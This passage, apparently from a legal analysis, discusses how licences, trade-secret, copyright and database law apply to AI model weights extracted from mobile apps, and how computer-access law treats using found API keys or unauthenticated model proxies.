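If a licence bans reverse engineering, breaking the ban can be a breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced such a ban against a company that had copied features of a competitor's software. Breaching the licence does not necessarily make the copying trade-secret theft, however. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California, applying state law, rejected a trade-secret claim based on reverse engineering that breached a user licence. The American Act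 refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, which is arguably different from a promise not to decompile an app.

European lawyers disagree about whether a licence can prohibit reverse engineering because Article 3 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive is ambiguous. It requires the person studying a product to be free from any valid duty that limits acquiring the secret, but this condition may apply to all products or only to those held privately. On the second reading, a licence could not take away the right to study an app that anyone can download. The Directive's preamble favours the owner by treating reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but it adds that other laws can limit such agreements.

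A contract also binds only the people who accept it. Someone who gets Fernleaf's package from an archive of old apps may never have seen the licence. If a customer extracts the weights in breach of the licence and passes them on, the developer may have a claim against the recipient, but only if the recipient knew or should have known that the weights were obtained wrongfully.

An owner who wins in court can get damages and an order to stop the use of the weights. Under the American Act, a court can award up to triple damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Neither remedy makes the weights secret again if the thief has published them, and people who later download them in good faith may be free to use them.

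### Copyright in weights is unsettled

Copyright does not depend on secrecy, so it would give developers a simpler claim if it covered weights. Whether it does is unsettled in both the US and the EU. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that its owner credited entirely to a machine. Training sets the weights automatically, and engineers neither choose nor can predict the individual values. They do choose the data, the network's structure and the training settings, so they could argue that the finished file expresses those creative choices.

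Model weights may not count as a computer program under American law, even if people call them software. The law defines a computer program as statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. The code that runs the model clearly fits this definition, but the weights may be only the data that the code works on.

The EU also protects databases that took substantial investment, even if they are not creative. A database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, but a single weight has little meaning outside its network. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating data does not count towards this protection, and training a model looks more like creating data than collecting it.

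Whether weights have copyright also affects the legal protection of encryption. American law forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. If weights have no copyright, a lock on the weights alone would not get this protection, although one that also guards the app's code might. Copyright in the app's code, pictures and text does not depend on whether the weights have copyright.

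Owners of training material may also have rights in a model's weights. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Both cases concerned claims over training material, so neither settled whether a developer owns the weights.

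### Using a found key to enter an account

Sending a found API key to a provider involves entering someone else's computer, unlike extracting a model from an app on one's own phone. This brings in the law on computer access, which can apply even if the key is not a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about whether passwords can be trade secrets, since a password's value lies mostly in the access it gives.

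The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also forbids trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, which could cover brokers who sell stolen model keys. Victims can also sue if their losses reach $5,000. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally gains access without right by getting past a security measure, except in minor cases.

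German courts have applied such a law to a password found in software. A programmer investigating a fault for a client found a plain-text password in a program made by Modern Solution and used it to open a database on the company's server that held data about other businesses' customers. The local court in Jülich at first refused to try the case because it considered the data poorly protected. The regional court in Aachen disagreed and treated the password as sufficient protection even though anyone could extract it. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined the programmer €3,000, and the Aachen court rejected an appeal later that year.

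The developer's carelessness was therefore not a defence, nor was the programmer's public disclosure of the security flaw. Researchers who test keys by sending them to the issuer take a similar legal risk, even if they send only one harmless request. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not stop companies from suing.

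Open proxies are a harder case because a stranger has no security measure to get past. The servers behind 92 of the iOS apps in Gao and colleagues' study answered requests that carried no credential. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A developer whose server requires no credential would find it harder to argue that a visitor broke in, although using the model at the developer's expense could still break other laws, such as those on fraud.
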